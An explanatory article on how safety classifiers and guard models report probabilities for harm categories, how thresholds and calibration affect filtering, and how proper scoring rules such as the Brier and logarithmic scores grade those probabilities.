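# Scoring the probabilities that safety classifiers assign to categories of harmful content

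## What a safety classifier reports and why its uncertainty matters

A safety classifier is a model that judges whether a message to or from an AI system breaks a content policy, which sets out what users may ask for and what the system may produce. Companies that run AI chatbots use these classifiers as a filter against misuse. The classifier reads text, and in some products also images, and returns a verdict that other software acts on. Researchers call a classifier a guard model when it is itself a language model trained for this job.

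A filter can check a chatbot's input or its output. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* explains that an input guard screens the prompt before the main model answers, so blocking a prompt also saves the cost of answering it. An output guard screens the reply, so it catches harmful answers to innocent-looking requests. Some companies screen more than the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers on that model check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

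The policy is usually a written document. For guard models that take their rules at the time of use, Artificial Analysis wrote one that forbids requests for help with violence, weapons, fraud and several other harms, but allows people to discuss the same topics for education, news, fiction or prevention. For example, it forbids asking for instructions to build a pipe bomb but allows asking about the deadliest terrorist attacks in history. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from a similar set of rules, under which its model Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical-weapon substances. Because these policies allow some requests about a subject and forbid others, many messages could be judged either way.

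### From a verdict to an action

The simplest filter has three actions: allow the message, send it to a human reviewer, or block it. Real systems vary these actions. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers who use the company's free classifier, suggests uses such as filtering content, routing a request to review and taking steps against accounts that repeatedly submit flagged material. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a system that passes a request to a model with weaker biology skills when the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5 fires.

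The action a system takes often depends on the kind of harm, so the system needs to know the harm category as well as whether the text is unsafe. Anthropic's system currently sends blocked biology requests to one substitute model and blocked requests about offensive hacking to another. The guard model in *GLiGuard* (2026) sorts text into 14 harm categories so that an operator can apply a different policy to each and keep records for audits.

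A false alarm occurs when a filter acts on a harmless message, and a miss occurs when it lets a harmful one through. Both errors appear in Hu's *Safety-Flag*, a July 2026 comparison that tested a range of models on about 1,400 items from seven public test sets. Two of the general-purpose language models raised a false alarm by flagging a sentence in which someone describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. Another model missed a statement that public schools should exclude disabled children, which contains no slur but which the test set's human raters had marked as toxic.

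A model can flag harmless content much more often than it misses harmful content, or the reverse. In Hu's test, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed only 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. Neither model was built as a safety classifier, and dedicated guard models raised fewer false alarms on average. But their results show why an overall error rate is a poor guide to how a filter will affect its users.

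When a classifier reports a probability, the operator can shift the balance between the two errors by moving the threshold, the probability at or above which the filter acts. The prompt filter in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) blocks any prompt whose computed probability of being harmful is at least 0.25, so it blocks a prompt at 0.30 even though that prompt is more likely harmless than harmful. Google's *Safety settings* lets developers who build on its Gemini models choose "block few", "block some" or "block most" as the threshold for each harm category.

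How low a threshold should be depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. A children's education service and a tool for crime novelists could reasonably set quite different thresholds on the same classifier. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology queries blocked because it judged that misuse in that field could be catastrophic. Its classifiers also block a band of requests that are very likely benign, which the company calls a safety margin. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that rewritten rules and a retrained classifier had cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its own testing. It chose a wider margin for the later Fable 5.1 because that model was better at hacking.

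### What a single label leaves out

Suppose a filter labels a message "unsafe" whenever harm is more likely than not. Messages with a 51% probability of harm and messages with a 99% probability both get this label. If the probabilities are accurate, the filter would block about 49 harmless messages out of every hundred at 51%, and about one out of every hundred at 99%. An operator might want to block messages at 99% and have a person review those at 51%, but cannot do so using only the label. Messages at 49% and 1% are likewise both labeled "safe".

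Some guard models add a middle label. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, covers guards that sort text into safe, controversial and unsafe. The middle label helps with sending doubtful cases to review, but the guard's developers still set its boundaries, and a message that is almost safe gets the same label as one that is almost unsafe.

There is some evidence that the lost information is useful. Hu ranked each general-purpose model's answers by confidence and set aside the less confident half, as if for human review. Averaged over the models, the error rate was 15% on the remaining answers, compared with 26% on all answers. The models and their answers were unchanged, so the improvement came entirely from using confidence to choose which answers to set aside.

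Probabilities also separate the classifier's estimate of how likely each kind of harm is from the operator's decision about what to do, which takes the consequences into account. In *From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules*, Resin (2023) gives this separation as a main reason for preferring probabilities, since a decision based only on the most likely class can turn out badly when some errors are much worse than others. OpenAI's classifier returns both a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. In OpenAI's sample output for a frame from a war film, violence scores 0.86 and is flagged, while graphic violence scores 0.38 and is not. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that OpenAI does not disclose the threshold that turns scores into flags. Developers who use only the flags therefore accept an unknown threshold, but they can choose their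 own if they use the scores.

A probability of harm measures how likely content is to be harmful, not how severe the harm would be. Google illustrates this with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up." The first might get the higher probability of being unsafe, though many readers would call the second more severe. The version of the filter described in Google's *Safety and content filters* therefore gives each category a separate severity score. In the document's example of a blocked response, dangerous content has a probability of 0.95 and a severity of 0.43.

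### When the stated probabilities are wrong

All of this assumes that the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the messages to which it assigns a 70% probability of harm should be harmful. A score between 0 and 1 is not automatically calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the calibration of nine guard models but left out commercial moderation services because their scores cannot simply be read as probabilities.

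The tested guard models tended to be overconfident. On one set of prompts, most predictions from Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard had a confidence between 90% and 100%, well above the models' accuracy. Hu found the same tendency in general-purpose models, whose average confidence was 94% and average accuracy was 74%. An operator who trusted such numbers would block many messages that should have gone to a reviewer. If a classifier reports about 99% confidence for almost every message, its probabilities add little information beyond its labels.

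How well calibrated a classifier looks also depends on prevalence, the share of messages that are harmful or that fall in a given category. Hu built a test in which about half the items were harmful, so that a model could not look good just by flagging everything. By contrast, ToxicChat, a collection of real prompts that people sent to a public chatbot demonstration, is roughly 7% toxic according to Artificial Analysis. Hu also calculated which general-purpose model's errors would be least harmful to an operator at different prevalences. When one message in a hundred is harmful, that model is OLMo-2-7B, even though it missed more than half of the harmful items in the test, and even if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Nearly all the traffic is harmless at that prevalence, so raising few false alarms matters more than catching most of the harmful messages.

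### One message, six classes

To compare the possible reports, suppose a user asks a chatbot how long a person can be held in a choke before passing out. The user might be a judo student, a novelist, someone who plans to hurt another person, or someone thinking of self-harm. Suppose the policy assigns every message to exactly one of six classes, which are "safe" and five categories of harm. Among many messages that the classifier can't distinguish from this one, 60% are safe, 25% fall under violence, 9% under self-harm, 3% under hate, 2% under weapons and 1% under fraud. These shares are the true probabilities. No real operator knows them, but assuming them here lets us check whether a grading method rewards the right answer.

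A classifier that got everything right could report its findings in any of three forms:

| Class | Full predictive distribution | List of the two likeliest classes | Single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.60 | 0.60 | Safe |
| Violence | 0.25 | 0.25 | |
| Self-harm | 0.09 | not listed | |
| Hate | 0.03 | not listed | |
| Weapons | 0.02 | not listed | |
| Fraud | 0.01 | not listed | |

The predictive distribution gives a probability for every class, and the probabilities sum to one. (OpenAI's category scores are not such a distribution. Each score is for a separate yes-or-no question, and a picture can be both violent and graphic, so the scores can sum to more than one, as the war film's 0.86 and 0.38 do.) The shorter report gives only the *k* most likely classes and a probability for each, with *k* equal to two here. Resin calls this a probabilistic top-*k* list and proposed it for problems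 with so many classes that a complete distribution is impractical or impossible to specify.

The single label is correct in that "safe" is the most likely class. A filter that acted on it would allow the message, although 40 of every hundred such messages are harmful. A filter with *Reflex-Guard*'s threshold of 0.25 would block the message because the total probability of harm is 0.40. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* instead measures how harmful a response is by its highest category score, which is sensible when each category has a separate yes-or-no score and the aim is to reduce the worst one. Applied to six exclusive classes, this method would give 0.25, the probability of violence, and a filter with a threshold of 0.30 would allow the message even though the total probability of harm is higher.

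For choosing only whether to block or allow, the two-class list is as good as the full distribution, since the probability of harm is one minus the 0.60 for "safe". It is not enough if the filter treats categories differently. Suppose the operator wants to show a crisis line number whenever the probability of self-harm reaches 0.08. The two-class list leaves 0.15 for four unnamed classes, and self-harm could have all of that or none of it. A three-class list would include self-harm at 0.09, which is above the threshold. It would not show how the remaining 0.06 is divided among hate, weapons and fraud, and an operator as worried about weapons as Anthropic is about biology might care whether that class has a probability of 0.02 or 0.05.

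Suppose the message turns out to belong under violence, to which the classifier gave a probability of 0.25. An outcome with that probability should happen one time in four, so a single message cannot show whether 0.25 was the right figure. Accuracy, the share of messages whose most likely class was correct, does not help much, because it would count this forecast as an error and treat it the same as one that had put "safe" at 0.99. An operator needs a way to score each forecast against its outcome so that, over many messages, no classifier can expect a better score than it would get by reporting the true probabilities. Formulas with this property are called proper scoring rules.

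Scoring rules are hard to apply to safety classifiers. Most messages are harmless, so an average over all traffic mostly reflects easy cases, while the operator cares most about the few harmful messages. Unlike weather forecasters, classifiers also face people who try to fool them. Anthropic warns that sophisticated misusers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and a score measured on last month's messages may not hold for prompts that someone has since written to get past the filter. These problems raise the question of whether a single number can grade a classifier's probabilities fairly.

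## How classifiers produce these probabilities

Two classifiers can both return 0.80 for a message when one number estimates the chance that the message breaks the policy and the other might measure how severe the harm would be. Whether a scoring rule can be used to grade such a number depends on how the classifier produced it.

### From label words to a probability

Like other language models, most guard models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to write that token next. A guard model reads the policy and the conversation, then writes a label word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Liu and colleagues give the usual way to turn the logits of the label words into a probability:

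*p*(unsafe) = exp(*u*) / (exp(*u*) + exp(*s*))

Here *u* is the logit of "unsafe" and *s* is the logit of "safe". Dividing by the sum renormalizes the scores so that the two probabilities add up to one. If *u* is 2 and *s* is 1, exp(2) is about 7.39, exp(1) is about 2.72, and the probability of "unsafe" is 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. The probability depends only on *u* − *s*, so logits of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73. A difference of 5 gives 0.993.

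The formula leaves out every other word the model might have written. Suppose a model gives "unsafe" a 6% chance of coming next, "safe" a 3% chance, and other words, such as the start of an apology, the remaining 91%. Renormalizing gives "unsafe" 0.67, which is its probability given that the model writes one of the two labels. This condition should matter little for a guard model that almost always writes one of them, but it could matter for a general-purpose model doing the same job.

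Most guards name a harm category only after writing "unsafe", so their category probabilities are also conditional on that verdict. In the previous section's question about chokes, the true probability of harm was 0.40. A perfect guard would give violence a probability of 0.625 conditional on the message being harmful, and multiplying the two gives the 0.25 for violence in the full distribution. In practice the guard would probably write "safe" for this message and stop, so an operator would have to insert "unsafe" and read the logits that follow to get the category probabilities. Liu and colleagues tested only the choice between safe and unsafe, partly because guards and test sets use different lists of categories. Their finding of overconfidence therefore doesn't cover category probabilities.

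A guard can also produce a probability without writing a label. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes ResponseGuard, which screens a chatbot's replies. ResponseGuard condenses the request, the reply and any image into one list of numbers. It then compares that list with two learned reference points for safe content and four for harmful content, and converts the difference in similarity into a probability. A verdict takes about 68 milliseconds, which is fast enough to check a reply after every sentence.

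### One probability per category

The formula for two label words is the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)), where *z* is the difference between the two logits. A classifier can instead compute one logit for each harm category and apply the sigmoid to each logit, which gives a separate yes-or-no probability for every category.

According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *DuoGuard*, DuoGuard is a small safety classifier built on the open language models Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, with versions of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Its developers trained it alongside a second model that generated examples in several languages, and the two models improved together. DuoGuard returns 12 probabilities, which, like OpenAI's category scores, need not sum to one. Eleven are for kinds of harm, such as violent crimes, privacy violations and self-harm, and one is for jailbreak prompts, which are meant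 to get around a chatbot's safety rules.

Mozilla.ai's software flags any of its 12 categories with a probability above 0.5 and reports the highest probability as the overall risk. This figure can understate the chance that a message is harmful in some way. Suppose two categories each have a probability of 0.45 and the rest are at zero. The software flags nothing and reports a risk of 0.45. If the two harms always occur together, 0.45 is right, but if they never do, the chance of harm is 0.90. The 12 probabilities alone are not enough to determine which is the case.

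*GLiGuard* combines both designs. It renormalizes the scores for "safe" and "unsafe" so that they sum to one, and applies a separate sigmoid to each of its 14 harm categories. If the model predicts any harm category, a fixed rule makes the verdict on a prompt "unsafe", whatever the safe-or-unsafe probability was. The guard can therefore give "safe" a probability of 0.90 and still return "unsafe". To score the 0.90, an operator has to compare it with the true label rather than with the verdict.

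### Confidence in words or digits

Some systems ask the model how confident it is, and software reads the answer, such as "90%", from the text. This works even when the operator cannot see the logits. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compares stated confidence with label-word probabilities on two tasks, classifying unsafe content and detecting made-up facts. The system was allowed to wrongly flag only 1% of the negative cases. On several datasets, stated confidence caught none of the cases it should have flagged. On average, it caught 15.5% of them when the model reasoned first and 10% when it did not, and label-word probabilities remained more effective. A model that states only a few round numbers would fail in this way, because no threshold can separate harmful and harmless messages that all received "95%".

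Training might improve the confidence estimates that language models state. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* describes Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards, a method that trains a language model to give a calibrated confidence estimate with each answer.

A number that a model writes out may measure something other than confidence. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a guard to write a risk score from 0 to 100 that measures severity. Their scoring guide divides the scale into five equal bands, from benign to extreme. An operator with a strict policy would flag content scoring 20 or higher, and one with a loose policy would flag content scoring 60 or higher. A score of 50 means the content is moderately severe, so it can't be read as a 50% probability. Ding and colleagues call the score calibrated, but they adjusted the training scores to agree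 with existing safe and unsafe labels, which is different from matching probabilities to observed frequencies.

### Comparing two explanations of the text

The guards described so far read a text and predict a label. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) built LLaDA-Guard, which instead measures how well each label predicts the text. They were concerned that ordinary guards rely on telltale phrases. When they showed several guards a prompt one word at a time, the phrase "credit card details" dominated the verdict, and moving it within the prompt could reverse the result.

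LLaDA-Guard uses a masked diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden words from the visible words on both sides. To check a prompt, it takes these steps:

1. It adds the label "unsafe", hides a random selection of the prompt's words, and computes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the hidden words.
2. It repeats this with other random selections and averages the results, after scaling each one up to the length of the whole prompt.
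3. It does the same with the label "safe".
4. It subtracts the "safe" result from the "unsafe" result.

A positive difference means the words are easier to predict under "unsafe", so the guard returns that label. To check a reply, the guard hides only words in the reply and leaves the user's prompt visible. Its training rewards a large difference in favor of the correct label. It also rewards predicting the text well under that label, since otherwise the guard could predict the text badly under both labels and still rank them correctly.

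Lek and colleagues apply the sigmoid to the difference to get a probability of harm. This assumes equal priors, meaning that safe and unsafe messages are equally common. Suppose a message is four times as likely under "unsafe" as under "safe". If half of all messages are unsafe, Bayes' rule gives odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.80. If only one message in a hundred is unsafe, the odds are 4 to 99 and the probability is about 0.04. The guard's formula returns 0.80 in both cases.

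The assumption fits the training data, since half of the 40,000 examples were safe and half unsafe. An operator who knows the prevalence can correct for it by adding the logarithm of the prior odds to the difference before applying the sigmoid. At a prevalence of 1%, this means subtracting about 4.6. The correction works only if the operator's harmful and safe messages each resemble their counterparts in the training data. It is also approximate, because the model can only estimate a lower bound on each log probability. Guards that write label words also learn from a particular mix of examples, so their probabilities can depend on a similar assumption, even though it doesn't appear in any formula.

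### Typed answers from decision models

A newer kind of model returns answers in a fixed format for other software to use. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) describes Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in early access in September 2026. Developers can ask Jev three main types of question. For a Choice, Jev picks one of several options the developer has named; for a Score, it grades the input by a rubric; and for a Noul, it estimates how likely a statement is to be true. In training Jev, TypeSafe aims for calibrated probabilities.

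An operator could use a Choice to get one distribution over "safe" and five mutually exclusive harm categories, or several Nouls to get a separate probability for each category. A Choice also returns a confidence value, but a scoring rule should use the probabilities themselves, because the confidence value summarizes how concentrated the whole distribution is. The published examples involve customer refunds and job applicants, so how close Jev comes to its goal on harmful content is an open question.

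### Why reasoning pushes scores toward 0 or 1

Some guards write out their reasoning before the label, and their label probabilities tend to be extreme. Na found that 99.8% of the scores from one such guard, GuardReasoner-VL, were at 0 or 1. According to Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, this happens because the reasoning already contains the conclusion by the time the model reaches the label, so writing the label is little more than copying. The label's probability therefore reflects how clearly the reasoning points to that label, not how likely the reasoning is to be right.

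They tested this on three general-purpose Qwen3 models. For each prompt in a moderation dataset, they sampled 64 answers with reasoning. Depending on the model, between 95% and nearly 100% of the answers gave the label a probability above 0.99, whether or not the label was correct. They then replaced the model's reasoning about a prompt with reasoning from a different prompt that had led to the opposite label. The label flipped in 92% to 100% of the moderation cases, and the new label also had a probability close to 1. Since the prompt had not changed, the high probability must have come from the reasoning.

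The guard outputs the probability of a label given the message and one particular piece of reasoning. The operator wants the probability given the message alone, which is an average over all the reasoning the guard might have written. The operator could estimate this average by running the guard several times. If six runs out of ten end in "safe", the estimate is 0.60, even if every run assigned 99% probability to its own label. But this would not help much with GuardReasoner-VL. When Na sampled its reasoning five times for each text, only 2.5% of the verdicts changed, so most averages would still be close to 0 or 1. Each run also takes about ten seconds.

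Rewarding a model for correct labels does not solve the problem either. Yaldiz and colleagues point out that such training can only reinforce answers the model already produces, and almost none of those have moderate probabilities. They therefore changed the training for the label itself. Their method pushes the label's probability toward 1 after a correct answer and pushes the probabilities toward an even split after a wrong one. This reduced overconfidence and kept accuracy about the same, but the targets are still too high. If a yes-or-no label is right 70% of the time, its average target is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.85, instead of 0.7.

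### What the moderation services return

Companies that offer moderation services rarely reveal how their models compute a score, so operators have to rely on the documentation to know what the score means.

OpenAI has described its category scores in different ways. The forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API* quotes older documentation saying the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". But *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of a new model, says the scores now more accurately represent the probability that content violates the relevant policy. The current guide calls them the model's confidence. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) includes figures on how well the scores rank content in each category but none on calibration, so developers would have to check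 the probabilities themselves.

Seven of OpenAI's 13 categories, including hate and harassment, cover only text. If a developer submits an image alone, OpenAI returns 0 for all seven, even if the image is hateful, so these zeros are not forecasts. The response lists which types of input each score applies to, so developers can leave such zeros out of any evaluation.

**Google** returns different outputs in different products. The Gemini filters on Google Cloud, which return the probability and severity scores described earlier, cover hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Google also sorts the probabilities into four levels, from negligible to high. Its sample outputs label probabilities from almost zero to 0.23 as negligible and 0.72 as medium. For recent models the filters are off by default, and when off, they return no ratings. According to Google's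 reference page, the ratings in one of its software libraries contain only the level and whether the filter blocked the content, so a developer using that library gets no numerical probability to score.

Microsoft grades hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high. For violence, it puts violent scenes in fiction at the low level and plans for a bombing at the high level. Because these levels describe severity, converting them to numbers between 0 and 1 would not turn them into probabilities.

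**Mistral** returns a "raw score" for each of 11 categories, which include jailbreaking and requests for medical, financial or legal advice. Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* does not define this score as a probability. It says the company chose the default thresholds that performed best on an internal test set. Like OpenAI, Mistral warns that developers may have to recalibrate policies that rely on the scores when the model changes.

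Mistral also lets developers attach a filter directly to a chatbot request and limit it to categories they choose. The response then contains only those categories. A missing category could therefore have any score, whereas a class left out of a probabilistic top-*k* list is no more likely than the last one listed.

None of the four services returns a single distribution over "safe" and the harm categories. A scoring rule gives a meaningful result only if the number is meant as the probability of something a person can later check. The table applies this test to each type of output.

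| Output | Example | Can it be scored as a probability? |
|---|---|---|
| Renormalized label-word scores | Guards tested by Liu and colleagues | Yes, for the question of safe or unsafe |
| Separate probability per category | DuoGuard | Yes, one category at a time |
| Confidence stated in digits | Method tested in *Reasoning's Razor* | Yes, if the prompt asks for a probability |
| Confidence stated in words | "Fairly sure" | Only after someone assigns a number to each phrase |
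| Comparison of how well each label predicts the text | LLaDA-Guard | Yes, but it assumes that half of all messages are harmful |
| Typed choice among options | Jev | Yes, as a full distribution if the options are exclusive and cover every case |
| Label probability after reasoning | GuardReasoner-VL | Yes, but it adds almost nothing to the label |
| Category scores described as probabilities | OpenAI; Google Cloud's probability scores | Yes, one category at a time, leaving out OpenAI's zeros for unsupported inputs |
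| Category scores with no stated meaning | Mistral | Only as a test of whether they behave like probabilities |
| Probability levels | Ratings in Google's software library | Only after someone assigns a number to each level |
| Severity levels or scores | Microsoft; FlexGuard; Google Cloud's severity scores | No |

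## How proper scoring rules reward accurate probabilities

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and the observed class into a number, with lower numbers counting as better. An operator averages these numbers over many messages and prefers the classifier with the lower average. (Some authors use the opposite sign. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards, so in their formulas higher is better.)

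The idea of proper scoring rules comes from weather forecasting. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Glenn Brier sought in 1950 a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". John McCarthy first clearly stated the condition such a rule must meet in 1956. The condition also matters for classifiers, because a developer who keeps whichever version scores best will end up with exaggerated probabilities if exaggeration improves the score.

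To state the condition, let *p*(*y*) be the true probability of class *y* and *q*(*y*) the probability that the forecast gives it. If *S*(*q*, *y*) is the score when class *y* occurs, the expected score is the average over all classes, weighted by their true probabilities:

*E*(*q*, *p*) = sum over all *y* of *p*(*y*) × *S*(*q*, *y*)

A rule is proper if *E*(*p*, *p*) ≤ *E*(*q*, *p*) for every true distribution *p* and every forecast *q*. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when *q* = *p*.

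The true probability depends on which messages the classifier can tell apart. In the earlier question about chokes, 60% of the messages that the classifier can't distinguish from one another are safe, so 0.60 is the best probability it can report. Waghmare and Ziegel give the general result that, over a stream of different messages, the expected score is lowest when each forecast matches the class frequencies given the information available. A classifier that could tell judo students from attackers would have better information and could achieve a lower average score.

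### The Brier and logarithmic scores

For a yes-or-no question, the binary Brier score is the squared gap between the reported probability *x* and the outcome, which is 1 for a harmful message and 0 for a harmless one. If the true probability of harm is *r*, the expected score is

*r*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *r*)*x*² = *x*² − 2*rx* + *r* = (*x* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*)

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when *x* equals *r*. The true probability is therefore the only report that minimizes the expected score, so the rule is strictly proper. For the choke question, where *r* is 0.40, an accurate report has an expected score of 0.24, and a report of 0.10 has an expected score of 0.33.

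With more than two classes, the Brier score adds up the squared gaps for all of them:

*B*(*q*, *y*) = (1 − *q*(*y*))² + the sum of *q*(*z*)² over every other class *z*

The same algebra shows that a forecast's expected score exceeds that of the true probabilities by the sum of (*q*(*z*) − *p*(*z*))² over all classes. That sum is zero only when the forecast matches the true probabilities, so this version is strictly proper too.

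The logarithmic score is simpler to write:

*L*(*q*, *y*) = −ln *q*(*y*)

Here the excess over the truth's expected score is the sum of *p*(*y*) × ln(*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)), known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It cannot be negative because ln *t* is never more than *t* − 1, and equals it only at *t* = 1. Substituting *q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*) for *t* shows that the excess is at least the sum of the true probabilities minus the sum of the forecast ones, which is zero. The excess is zero only if *q*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) for every class.

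We can compare the true distribution for the choke question with an overconfident forecast that gives "safe" a probability of 0.90, violence 0.05, self-harm 0.02, and each of the other three classes 0.01.

| Observed class | True probability | Brier, true distribution | Brier, overconfident | Logarithmic, true distribution | Logarithmic, overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.60 | 0.232 | 0.013 | 0.511 | 0.105 |
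| Violence | 0.25 | 0.932 | 1.713 | 1.386 | 2.996 |
| Self-harm | 0.09 | 1.252 | 1.773 | 2.408 | 3.912 |
| Hate | 0.03 | 1.372 | 1.793 | 3.507 | 4.605 |
| Weapons | 0.02 | 1.392 | 1.793 | 3.912 | 4.605 |
| Fraud | 0.01 | 1.412 | 1.793 | 4.605 | 4.605 |
| **Expected score** | | **0.568** | **0.703** | **1.099** | **1.441** |

The overconfident forecast scores better on every safe message, or 60% of the time. It scores worse on average because it loses more on each harmful message than it gains on each safe one. The worse forecast can therefore score better on a single message or even a handful. Under the Brier score, the expected gap between the two forecasts reaches twice its standard error after about 43 messages like this one.

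The logarithmic score is also a standard loss for training classifiers, since minimizing it is the same as maximum likelihood estimation. Guard models trained this way are still overconfident because a proper score rewards accurate probabilities in expectation over the whole population of messages, while training uses a finite sample. A large model can lower its score on that sample by learning the labels of particular examples with near certainty, which does not help with new messages.

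### Building a score from an entropy function

Even the true distribution has an expected Brier score of 0.568 on the choke question. This is the lowest achievable expected score, known as the scoring rule's entropy, and it measures how unpredictable the outcome is. If a message were 99% likely to be safe and 1% likely to be violent, the lowest achievable value would be about 0.02. An average of 0.57 could therefore be the best achievable on one test set and very poor on another, which is why Gneiting and Raftery advise care when comparing scores from different sets of cases.

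Weather researchers often correct for how hard events are to forecast by using a skill score, which divides a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the largest improvement possible. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. But for the Brier score on yes-or-no questions, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

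Entropy is also the raw material for making new scoring rules. McCarthy and the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to do this for a finite list of classes, and Gneiting and Raftery proved a general version. For a yes-or-no question, the recipe is as follows:

1. Choose a concave function *H* on the interval from 0 to 1, meaning a curve that bends downward, such as *H*(*x*) = *x*(1 − *x*).
2. Draw the tangent to the curve at the reported probability.
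3. Use the tangent's height at 1 as the score for a harmful message, and its height at 0 as the score for a harmless one.

At a report of 0.10, this curve has height 0.09 and slope 0.80. The tangent there has height 0.81 at the right end and 0.01 at the left end. These heights equal (1 − 0.10)² and 0.10², so the recipe produces the binary Brier score.

The recipe always gives a proper rule. The expected score is a weighted average of the tangent's heights at the two ends, and because the tangent is a straight line, this average equals the tangent's height at the true probability. With a true probability of 0.40, that height is 0.33. A concave curve never rises above its tangents, so the expected score cannot be lower than the curve's height at 0.40, which is 0.24. If the curve has no straight stretches, each tangent touches it at only one point and the rule is strictly proper.

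For several classes, the tangent line becomes a flat surface, and the formula is

*S*(*q*, *y*) = *H*(*q*) + *h*(*y*) − the sum of *q*(*z*) × *h*(*z*) over all classes *z*

where *h*(*z*) is the slope of *H* in the direction of class *z*, taken at the forecast. Choosing one minus the sum of the squared probabilities as *H* gives the Brier score. Choosing Shannon's entropy, minus the sum of *q*(*z*) × ln *q*(*z*), gives the logarithmic score. The converse also holds, apart from technical exceptions involving infinite scores: every proper rule comes from some concave function. For any fixed forecast, the expected score is a straight-line function of the true probabilities. The truth's expected score is the lowest of all these lines at each point, and the lower edge of a set of straight lines is always concave.

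The gap between the tangent and the curve is the expected loss from misreporting. This gap is called a divergence, and it measures how far the forecast is from the true probabilities. For the Brier score, it is the squared straight-line distance between them, which is 0.135 for the overconfident forecast in the table. For the logarithmic score, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0.341 for the same forecast.

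The logarithmic loss changes when the forecast and the true probabilities trade places, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. Suppose the overconfident forecast were correct and a cautious classifier reported the original probabilities. The Brier loss would still be 0.135, but the logarithmic loss would fall to 0.236. In this example, the logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence.

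### Why absolute error and accuracy fall short

Squaring the gaps may look like an arbitrary choice, and a developer might prefer to average the plain gaps between forecasts and outcomes. This absolute error is not proper. If a message has a 0.40 probability of harm and the classifier reports *x*, the expected absolute error is

0.40 × (1 − *x*) + 0.60 × *x* = 0.40 + 0.20*x*

When the true probability is 0.40, reporting 0.40 gives an expected absolute error of 0.48, while reporting 0 gives a lower error of 0.40. Under absolute error, the best report is 0 for any true probability below one half and 1 for any above it.

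The same thing happens with six classes. Summing the absolute gaps gives an expected error of 1.136 for the true distribution, 0.890 for the overconfident forecast and 0.800 for complete certainty that the message is safe. This sum always equals 2 − 2*q*(*y*), so it ranks forecasts the same way as the linear score, which is the probability given to the observed class. Gneiting and Raftery note that the linear score has intuitive appeal but encourages forecasters to put too much probability on the most likely outcomes. The guard models that Liu and colleagues tested already tended to be overconfident, so absolute error would reward a fault that an operator needs to detect.

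Accuracy fails in a milder way, because it is proper but not strictly proper. Its lower-is-better form, the zero-one loss, is 1 when the most likely class is wrong and 0 when it is right. For the choke question, the true distribution has an expected loss of 0.40, because "safe" is wrong 40% of the time. No forecast can do better, but the overconfident forecast and a forecast that gives "safe" a probability of 1 have the same expected loss, because both also rank "safe" as most likely.

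The entropy construction explains the tie. The concave function for the zero-one loss is one minus the largest probability. On a yes-or-no question, its graph is two straight lines that meet in a peak at one half, so the tangent at 0.10 runs along the whole left line and also touches the curve at 0.40. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) states that the loss "cannot distinguish between forecasts that are on the same side" of the threshold.

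A bare label can still be compared with probability forecasts under the Brier score. Resin treats the label as a forecast with probability 1 for the named class, which makes the Brier score exactly twice the zero-one loss. On the choke question, a filter that reports only "safe" has an expected score of 0.80, compared with 0.703 for the overconfident forecast and 0.568 for the true probabilities. This comparison is not possible under the logarithmic score, because the label gives every other class a probability of zero, which makes the expected score infinite.

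### Choosing between the two rules

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the observed class. Suppose a message is violent and two classifiers each gave violence a probability of 0.25. One put the remaining 0.75 entirely on "safe", and the other spread it evenly over the other five classes. Both get a logarithmic score of 1.386, but their Brier scores are 1.125 and 0.675. Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi (2026) point out in *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* that the Brier score is better when the misplaced probability is spread out than when it is all on one wrong class.

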